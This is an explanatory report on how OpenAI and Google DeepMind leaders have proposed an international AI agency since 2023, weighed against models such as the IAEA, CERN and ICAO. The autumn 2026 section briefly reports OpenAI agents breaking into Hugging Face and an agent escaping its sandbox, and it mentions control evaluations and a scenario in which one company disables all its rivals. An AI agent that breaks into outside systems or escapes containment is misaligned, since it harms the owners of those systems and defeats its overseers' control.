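# What AI company leaders have said about an international AI agency since 2023

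## What would an international AI agency do, and what are the models for it?

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which several states would jointly set rules for advanced artificial intelligence, assess it or inspect it. Academics had suggested versions of the idea for years, but it reached a wide public in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies said their technology might need such a body. In May of that year, OpenAI's leaders named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Others pointed to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

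The phrase "international agency" can cover at least four different jobs. An agency for AI could assess the science, like the IPCC; do joint research, like CERN; set standards that each state then applies at home, like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); or inspect, like the IAEA, and restrict. Someone who wants "an IPCC for AI" is asking governments to commission a scientific report every few years, while someone who wants "an IAEA for AI" is asking them to let foreign inspectors in.

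### Reports, laboratories and standards

The IPCC is a panel of 195 member governments that meets in full session at least once a year. Volunteer scientists assess the published research, and governments then approve the summaries line by line. Governments and other organisations fund the panel through voluntary contributions to a trust fund, according to the research library Altiorem. The panel cannot compel anyone to act, and its founders never meant it to. Its assessments inform the UN climate negotiations but "do not tell policymakers what actions to take" (IPCC, 2024).

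CERN, outside Geneva, builds and runs particle accelerators that its members would struggle to afford alone. About two dozen states belong, nearly all of them European, and a treaty commits them to sharing a budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. In 2026, Germany's share is about 20% and France's about 13%. Each member state has one vote on the governing council. According to CERN, a simple majority can settle most questions, but the council aims for near-unanimity. CERN can hold its members to their dues and decide what happens on its own site. It has no authority over physicists elsewhere, so a "CERN for AI" would not by itself restrain any company.

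ICAO comes closer to regulation. It dates from a 1944 convention, its member states fund it, and it helps them agree on technical standards for flying. Each country then writes the standards into its own law. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, interpreting and applying them is "a sovereign regulatory responsibility" of national authorities. ICAO audits its 193 member states, but only on their laws, resources and capacity to oversee aviation. It does not audit airlines or airports. It also cannot shut down a route or close a country's airspace, according to *International Civil Aviation Organization* (2022) by EUROAVIA, the European aerospace students' association. The standards have force because other states can refuse flights from a country that falls short.

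### How the IAEA inspects

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. In the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the director general proposed dues of about €439 million for 2026, including about €172 million for inspection work, split among 180 member states on a scale adapted from the UN's. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a June statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), EU governments complained that more than half of the members had yet to pay and that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August.

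The IAEA's checks, called "safeguards", begin with a legal agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. A state with a full agreement must then tell the agency about its stocks, imports, exports and flows of nuclear material, and about the design of its nuclear facilities, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*.

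Inspectors check the declaration by auditing a plant's records against the state's report, verifying the material itself, taking environmental samples, and installing seals and cameras, according to the IAEA overview of the system. Routine inspections cover only agreed points through which material should flow. An optional add-on, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors access to far more, including every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours' notice. It exists because a state can declare some of its material honestly and hide the rest, roughly as Iraq did before 1991. Of the 191 states, 144 had accepted the protocol by mid-2025.

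Nuclear inspections work partly because inspectors know what to count. A Department of Energy booklet lists 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough to make a bomb possible. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of fresh material of either kind within a month. People disagree about whether AI has anything as easy to count.

The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state at the end of each yearly cycle, according to its *Safeguards explained*. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still refuses, the board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for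 the return of material that the agency or its members supplied. The full membership can also suspend the state's rights. The agency has no powers beyond these. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them.

Iran has been through this procedure twice. The agency's part was much the same both times, but the outcome depended on whether the major powers agreed. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and, when it did not, imposed a series of sanctions. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance (UK government, 2025). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged ones. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports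 Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says that the board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia and China opposed, and that Council action was unlikely. By 1 October the two countries had vetoed a US-backed panel of experts on Iran sanctions, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

Those powers also face much lighter rules. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold the vetoes, and does not require them to accept safeguards. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, they volunteer certain facilities and the agency picks from that list. For 2022, Hiroshima for Peace lists only one storage facility in the United States, another in Russia, and a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, accept checks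 only on specified items. Most of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China, so an AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly would apply its lightest rules to the two countries with the most to inspect.

### Two American bodies: the FAA and FINRA

Company leaders also cite two national regulators. One is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers and can ground a type already in service. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, after two crashes that killed 346 people.

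The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that polices securities brokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join it and fund it through fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, fines them and can bar individuals from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. People who want a "FINRA for AI" are proposing that the industry pay for its own regulator, under government supervision.

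Asking for an FAA for AI is different from asking for an IAEA, even when the same person does both in one speech. The US Congress can create a national regulator without the consent of China or any other country. Such a regulator has courts and police behind it and can stop a product on the day it finds a fault. The IAEA has never had comparable powers. But a US regulator reaches only companies that operate in the United States or want to sell there, and it can do little about a model that a developer in Hangzhou trains and uses at home. An international body could in principle cover both, but it would have weaker powers and take years to negotiate. A leader who switches from asking for an IAEA to asking for an FAA is therefore asking for stronger powers over fewer companies.

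The FAA and ICAO models can also be combined. The FAA is one of the national authorities that apply ICAO's standards, and an international AI body modeled on ICAO would need national regulators to apply its standards.

### The models applied to AI

In July 2023, two months after OpenAI's leaders invoked the IAEA, eleven researchers published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper on which of these models would suit AI. It was not the first attempt, and it cites a 2018 proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI as well as OpenAI's own statement. The paper is useful here partly because three of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI and another was an OpenAI contractor. The others included academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper is research, not a statement of either company's policy.

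"International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would combine the jobs of ICAO and the IAEA by setting standards, helping states apply them and possibly monitoring compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would get advanced AI to countries that cannot build it, a job that none of the four classic models covers. Its main precedent is Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries.

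Putting standards and inspection in one body makes sense because the paper describes monitoring as a matter of degree. In the least intrusive form, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stronger form, an agency audits national regulators, as ICAO does. In the most intrusive form, it would detect and inspect large data centres, a role partly analogous to the IAEA's. According to the paper, more intrusive monitoring is harder to get states to agree to. On this view, "an ICAO for AI" could grow into "an IAEA for AI" if governments became frightened enough, though this isn't guaranteed.

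The paper describes several difficulties. The IPCC's latest assessment at the time had 234 scientific authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was far less developed in 2023. International standard-setting is slow, but a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later. A joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies where their work is most needed, and the companies would hesitate to share models that are their main commercial asset.

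The hardest problem is giving a state with a strong AI industry a reason to join. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on taking part. States could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as they turn away flights from countries that fail ICAO's tests. Both ideas depend on a group of states strong enough for exclusion to hurt. Ho and colleagues note that a club of like-minded countries would decide faster but might find it harder to bring in others later. They leave open whether to form such a club, and do not claim that their four institutions are the best way to divide the work.

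### The companies and the people who speak for them

Five companies matter most to this history. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind began as a London start-up. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI laboratory in April 2023. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and also builds its own models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became the best-known American advocate of releasing models for anyone to download and modify.

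AI company leaders sometimes speak for their company and sometimes for themselves, and several have changed jobs since 2023. Mustafa Suleyman was running a start-up, Inflection AI, when he made his remarks that year, so they don't represent the position of Microsoft, which he joined later. Yann LeCun often argued in a personal capacity while he was at Meta.

| Company | Person | Post |
|---|---|---|
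| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023 after the board dismissed him |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Co-founder; president since 2022 |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder; chief scientist until May 2024, when he left and soon co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and has led it since |
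| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder; chief executive since 2021 |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark | Co-founder in 2021; long its head of policy |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | Chief executive since February 2014; also chairman since 2021 |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | President since 2015; also vice chair since 2021 |
| Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Head of Microsoft AI since March 2024; earlier a co-founder of DeepMind and of Inflection AI |
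| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder; chief executive since 2004 |
| Meta | Nick Clegg | Joined in 2018; president of global affairs from 2022 to January 2025 |
| Meta | Joel Kaplan | Succeeded Clegg as head of global affairs in January 2025 |
| Meta | Yann LeCun | Joined in 2013; chief AI scientist from 2018 until he left at the end of 2025 |

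## What has OpenAI asked for since 2023?

In one week of May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for both national and international regulation of AI and made the comparison with the IAEA famous. On 16 May Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create a federal agency to license the most powerful AI models. On 22 May Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence on the company's website. By 2025 Altman had stopped asking for licensing. He described a more limited international authority in 2024, and the company's main policy post of 2025 did not include one. OpenAI proposed one again in 2026, this time led by the United States.

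### The Senate hearing, 16 May 2023

Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for challenging the AI industry's claims. In his opening statement, Altman suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain threshold of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He went further when Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, saying he would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale, with the power to take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023).

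Montgomery instead proposed what IBM called "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the uses that could do the most harm, but would not regulate the technology itself. Altman's licence would depend on how capable a model was, regardless of how it was used. OpenAI has kept to that approach in nearly all its proposals since. The kind of agency its leaders had in mind would cover only a few models, and they have proposed choosing those models by capability or by the computing power used to train them.

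At the hearing, Altman and Marcus both favored a regulator for AI, preferably an international one (Associated Press, 2023). Marcus compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration, and Altman cited the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. Altman told the senators that the United States should lead but that regulation had to be global to work. He admitted that this might sound naive, but said countries had done it before with the IAEA. In his opening statement, he had already called American leadership "critical" because powerful AI should be developed with democratic values in mind. The US-led forum he proposed three years later draws as much on this testimony as on the better-known post.

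### "Governance of superintelligence", 22 May 2023

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They compared the technology to nuclear energy and synthetic biology, and argued that because it might threaten humanity's existence, the world could not just react to events. They called for coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and the technical means to make a superintelligence safe. They described the last as an open research question and said little more about it.

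OpenAI's leaders suggested two ways to coordinate development. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join. Or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI's capability to "a certain rate per year", backed by a new organisation. Either way, the aim was to keep development safe and give society a chance to absorb it. The yearly cap is arguably more drastic than the IAEA-style agency the post became known for, because it would bind every leading company even when nobody had found anything wrong with its models.

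OpenAI's May 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" said that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA". Any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international body that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and impose restrictions on deployment and security.

The authority OpenAI proposed only partly resembles the real IAEA, which inspects and audits but cannot keep a product out of service, as the FAA can. OpenAI's proposed authority would also cover "any effort" above the threshold, without the lighter rules that apply to the five recognised nuclear powers. The three men therefore proposed a body stronger than the IAEA and harder for the United States or China to accept.

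Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that inspectors track computing power and energy. They wrote that this "could go a long way" and give some hope that the idea was workable. The largest training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they leave traces that an outsider might find. They gave no figure for the threshold.

They also described a sequence in which companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what an agency might one day require, individual countries could then put the rules into force, and the international agency would come last. This order makes OpenAI's later record harder to judge, because a defender of the company can describe almost any voluntary standard or national rule as a step toward the agency. A fair test is whether the company kept mentioning the international agency, and from the middle of 2024 until early 2026 it mostly did not.

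"Governance of superintelligence," published by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in May 2023, proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The three wrote that the risks of existing systems seemed in line with those of other internet technologies, and that applying the same rules to weaker technology would draw attention away from the dangerous kind. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide issues such as what an AI may say. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have been exempt, and the proposal would have restricted OpenAI very little in 2023 because it covered only systems that nobody had yet built.

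Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. They gave two reasons for building the technology. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because it grew cheaper to build each year and more groups were trying. In their view, stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. There is some tension here, since an agency able to find every project above a threshold would also need to do a good deal of monitoring. They evidently thought that tracking a few very large projects was feasible and that policing a total ban was not.

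They did not mention China, name the states that would found the authority, or explain what would happen to a developer that turned inspectors away.

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which OpenAI dates to 22 June 2023, illustrates the voluntary first step. It describes more than six months of work on GPT-4 before its release. Outside specialists looked for ways to make the model misbehave, and the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made a preliminary check of whether it could carry out certain actions on its own. OpenAI invited these testers itself, whereas an authority that could "require audits" would not need the company's invitation.

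### 2024: one model among several

In May 2024, a year after the hearing, Altman said on the All-In podcast that frontier models might be able to cause significant global harm "in the not super distant future". According to DailyAI's *Sam Altman says international agency should monitor AI models* (2024), he still wanted an international agency to monitor the most powerful models. Windows Central reported that he compared this to regulating aeroplanes, with the agency making sure that developers tested their systems for safety.

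Altman's podcast proposal kept the threshold and the international body from 2023 but gave the body weaker powers. The authority proposed in 2023 could restrict how a developer deployed a system, while the agency he described on the podcast would ensure "reasonable safety testing", in the words of TubeGraph, a machine-made summary of the episode. According to the same summary, he also worried about "regulatory overreach" and about American states writing their own AI laws, concerns that do not appear in the 2023 post.

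Altman also doubted that legislation could keep up with such fast-changing technology. An agency can revise its tests every few months, while a legislature usually can't revise a statute that often. This is a good argument for having an agency, but it does less to settle the agency's powers, since somebody still has to write the law or treaty that creates it and decide whether it can stop a release. The aeroplane comparison also leaves those powers unsettled, because national regulators approve aircraft and no international agency does.

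On 25 July 2024 Altman published an op-ed in *The Washington Post* describing a contest between a democratic vision of AI, led by the United States, and an authoritarian one, which he associated with China and Russia. Ma (2024) covered it under the headline *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, his requests included better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models for governing AI globally. GZERO Media also read the op-ed as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

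Altman still mentioned the IAEA in the op-ed, but now as one possible model. Another was a network of the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up, with a fund to help countries that accepted democratic rules for AI expand their computing capacity. He also suggested ICANN, a non-profit that the US government helped create in 1998 to coordinate the internet's domain names and addresses. Unlike the IAEA, ICANN has no inspectors. Altman also said the world would have to keep talking to China.

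The change in OpenAI's view of the danger matters more than its longer list of requests. In 2023 it saw the danger in the technology itself, and the authority it proposed would treat any sufficiently powerful project alike, wherever it was. By July 2024 Altman placed much of the danger in who developed powerful AI first. He apparently wanted both an international inspectorate and a coalition of democracies, but each makes the other harder to achieve. An inspectorate has to apply the same rules to American and Chinese laboratories or neither country will let it in, while a coalition of democracies exists partly to keep its own side ahead.

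That September he told Oprah Winfrey, in a television special on AI, that one of the first tasks was for "the government" to work out how to test AI systems for safety, as it does with aircraft and new medicines. Quartz quoted him as saying that this was already happening. He was talking to a general American audience about a national job, so the fact that he didn't mention an international agency doesn't prove much by itself.

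### 2025: no agency

By the following spring, Altman was no longer asking for licensing. He testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that the United States would need "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" to keep winning in AI. He said the country should keep doing what had worked for so long and avoid "a silly mistake". Fortune contrasted this with his 2023 testimony, in which he proposed a federal agency to license and audit AI models.

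Some of the contrast comes from what Altman was asked. In 2023 the senators were mainly interested in safety and regulation, while their 2025 hearing was about competition. But Altman raised licensing in his 2023 opening statement, before anyone asked him about it.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its position in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a post dated 6 November and signed by the company. The post describes two schools of thought. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society has time to adapt with ordinary policy tools. OpenAI put AI with roughly the capabilities of the time in this category. It concluded that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses should face minimal extra regulation, and certainly not a "50-state patchwork" of state laws. It had already asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws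 in a filing that March.

The other school expects superintelligence to arrive too fast for society to adapt in the usual way. OpenAI reasoned that typical regulation would not achieve much in that case either. It thought developers would probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, and with agencies such as the AI safety institutes, on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. The safety institutes are government teams that evaluate models, generally by agreement with the companies.

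OpenAI's 2025 passage on public oversight kept the two-tier structure of its 2023 post but changed the emphasis. The 2023 post described an authority and then exempted ordinary models from it. The 2025 passage put the light treatment of ordinary models first, and its paragraph on superintelligence proposed no authority. The passage did not mention the IAEA, inspections, compulsory audits or restrictions on deployment. OpenAI still wrote that accountability to public institutions should be the priority, but added that the way of getting there might have to differ from the past.

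OpenAI proposed agreements among the companies instead of the agency. It said the leading laboratories should agree on shared safety principles, tell one another about new risks, and find ways to reduce the pressure to race. They might also agree on standards for "control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold even against a model trying to get around them. OpenAI compared these agreements to building codes and fire standards. The comparison somewhat weakens the proposal, because a building code has force when a public inspector can refuse a permit, and OpenAI had not proposed anyone with that job.

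In 2023 OpenAI had suggested that developers could agree on a slower pace, backed by an organisation. In 2025 it still raised the possibility of a slowdown, writing that safety research could inform "global decisions", such as whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. But it no longer proposed a yearly cap, and it left the decision for later without suggesting who should make it.

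### The first half of 2026: an international body again

Altman mentioned the IAEA by name again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 8 June, OpenAI published a plan on its website signed by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. "We have long believed there should ultimately be an international organization", Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*. The statements from 2023 and the 2024 podcast support this claim, but the November 2025 post does not suggest that belief.

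The organisation Altman and Pachocki described would help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. It should let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. This revives the 2023 idea of limiting the pace of development, but with occasional slowdowns instead of a fixed yearly rate. They said companies could not manage this alone because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". They did not give the organisation any power to inspect or audit.

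In the same post they named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing perhaps a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This invites suspicion, because OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI development while building the technology most likely to speed it up. They answered that making AI safe is a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. If they are right, slowing down too early would also slow the safety work. The argument is coherent, but OpenAI could use it to put off slowing down indefinitely.

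The proposal became more specific within weeks. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported on 17 June that Altman had raised the idea of a forum for global standards with the heads of government at the G7 summit in France. He set it out in a *Financial Times* op-ed on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he called for "a US-led international forum" that would establish accepted standards, provide expert and impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts.

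Altman cited global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. Financial standards, for instance on how much capital a bank must hold, work much like ICAO's aviation rules, with each country enforcing them at home. Only the IAEA inspects the regulated material directly, and inspection was not among the forum's three tasks. He cited the IAEA mainly as evidence that rivals can cooperate, since it began work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals.

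American leadership, which Altman had raised in oral testimony in 2023, was now part of the body's definition. The offer of access was also new. The 2023 post gave states no particular reason to submit to an international authority, whereas Altman's forum would offer them access, an inducement that Ho and colleagues had suggested in the summer of 2023. That inducement is strong for a country without advanced AI of its own but weak for China, which has many advanced systems of its own.

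Altman wrote that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely. He also argued that elected representatives, not the companies, should make the rules. "Democratic institutions must not cede their responsibilities to AI labs", he wrote, in a passage that the newsletter The Rundown AI reposted. The 2023 post was less clear about who should be in charge. SiliconANGLE pointed out that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can hardly see into. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that week that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if any agreement was enforceable.

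### Autumn 2026: endgames and limits

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the company unilaterally paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 21 September it called again for global standards under American leadership. Altman argued for common standards at the UN Security Council the same week, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

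In the middle of October Altman spoke to OpenAI's staff about where all this might end. What the public knows of the meeting comes from people who described it to a reporter, so it deserves more caution than his signed texts. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarised it at length. Altman presented the three endgames as proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely:

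- An international organisation like the IAEA would enforce AI safety standards. Altman leaned towards this one. It would need every country that develops frontier models to join.
- A body like CERN would in effect merge the main AI companies, or pool what they produce, and supply new models to the countries that cooperated. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who he said had suggested it about ten years earlier.
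- The first company to achieve recursive self-improvement would use the wealth it gained to strip every rival of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train AI. Altman named this one after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. He called it obviously bad and said that he had included it for completeness.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) led with the single dominant company, as most headlines did. The other two endgames are more useful for following OpenAI's position because both were already in the 2023 post. The IAEA-like organisation is the authority proposed in May 2023, and the merged laboratory is close to the government project that "many current efforts become part of". Three years later, Altman was still considering the same options in private. Some employees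 took the third option as a dig at Anthropic because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its core members.

He also told the staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. He said both cooperative endgames required large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that for the time being OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to sell shares to the public. As in any arms race, each company may prefer that everyone slow down, yet find that slowing down alone leaves it worse off and the world no safer. An international agency is supposed to remove that obstacle, so the obstacle is a poor excuse for waiting until the agency exists. OpenAI had, however, paused by itself in September, "at a real competitive cost," as it put it.

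OpenAI's latest text is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman, Brockman and the company signed on 30 November 2026. They argued that AI should give people more power over their lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed two principles for all the leading laboratories. The first is that the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

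The second principle is in one respect tougher than anything in the 2023 post, because the developer has to prove its case before it goes on. Under the 2023 proposal, the authority would test systems and could then impose restrictions, so it was largely up to inspectors to find problems. In 2023 Altman and Brockman called it risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence. Now they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

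For a yardstick they turned to perplexity, a measure that Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier as a basis for shared safety standards. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. Perplexity summarises how surprised the model is by real text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, arguing that the need for common safety measures outweighed that concern.

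Perplexity is a single number that tracks a model's general ability, while compute measures only what went into the model. But perplexity is harder to check from outside. An authority could try to estimate computing power and energy from chip sales and electricity use, as the 2023 post implied. To measure perplexity, it would need access to the model and a test text that the developer had not used in training, and it would have to use the same text to compare two companies' models. A limit on perplexity alone would also miss some progress, because later stages of training can make a model much better at practical tasks without making it better at predicting text. Altman and Brockman also suggested a more practical criterion, that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

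The November post gave no figure for the first limit, set no penalty for a laboratory that ignored it, and named nobody to check. It kept a version of the 2023 post's cap on growth but dropped the new organisation that was meant to back it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the post, called the cap a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a rule that requires proof before each step would bind a company if somebody could enforce it. According to 龙's account of the October report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already planning a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside each company. The founders had not yet agreed whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

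## What has Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed?

In October 2023, Demis Hassabis described three international bodies that governments could build one after another. In July 2026, he proposed that the United States start with a body of its own, and hoped other countries would follow. The "Demis plan" that Altman described to OpenAI's staff in October 2026 was a merger of the main AI companies, which goes much further than Hassabis's own recent proposals, as 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) pointed out.

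### October 2023: a panel, a laboratory and perhaps an auditor

Hassabis set out the 2023 sequence in an interview with *The Guardian* a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, Milmo (2023) reported his warning that the world had to act immediately on dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons. Hassabis thought governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and that everyone was now living with the consequences.

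DailyAI's *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) quotes Hassabis as saying that "we have to start with something like the IPCC", a scientific agreement that produces reports, and build up from there. Next he wanted "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", which would do its research internationally. He was less definite about the last step, saying that "maybe" there would "one day" be an equivalent of the IAEA, "which actually audits these things".

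Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman had recently called for such a panel, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Hassabis thought that none of the regulators people compared AI to was "directly applicable", though he saw lessons in them. In the part of the interview reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), he said that current systems posed no risk but the next few generations might, once they gained abilities such as planning and memory. By 2026 companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. By his reasoning, something stronger than a panel is probably needed now.

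The order matters because each step would require more of governments and companies, from commissioning reports, to funding and staffing a joint laboratory, to letting foreign inspectors into private data centres.

There is also a technical case for setting up the auditor last. IAEA inspectors know how much plutonium is enough for a bomb. In 2023 nobody had a comparable test for a dangerous AI model, so an auditor could have done little except check paperwork. The laboratory could have developed the tests that the auditor would later use.

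The drawback of starting with a body like the IPCC is that it takes time. The IPCC was founded in 1988, governments agreed on the first binding emissions targets in 1997, and the world emits more carbon dioxide now than it did then. Hassabis blamed slow coordination for the damage from climate change, but he recommended starting the same way climate policy did.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a memo on LessWrong, argues for pursuing an IAEA for AI instead. The memo argues that governments should reach political agreement first and then settle the technical details inside the new institution. The EU passed its AI Act before defining every technical threshold, then set up its AI Office to work on them. Governments took the same approach to protecting the ozone layer, agreeing first on the Vienna Convention and then on the Montreal Protocol, whose controls they tightened as experts reviewed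 the evidence.

The ozone example is the better of the two, since a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, much as a few now make frontier AI. But the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a company that agrees not to build a more capable model has nothing similar to sell.

Hassabis's order also differed from that of OpenAI's leaders, who had put the international agency last. All the bodies on his list were international from the start, and he gave national regulators no part in the sequence.

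### 2025: the same aim with less hope

Hassabis kept making the case in 2025, though he sounded less hopeful. In February, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, he argued that rules for AI work only if most nations agree to them. "It seems to be very difficult for the world to do", he told Axios in *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). "Just look at climate. There seems to be less cooperation." He had also cited climate policy in 2023, but as an example of a delay that the world must not repeat.

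In April he was still calling for a research hub like CERN and an oversight body like the IAEA, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025). DailyAI did not mention the climate-style panel. Hassabis may have thought the panel less urgent because something like it now existed. The first full International AI Safety Report, a research review led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, had come out in January.

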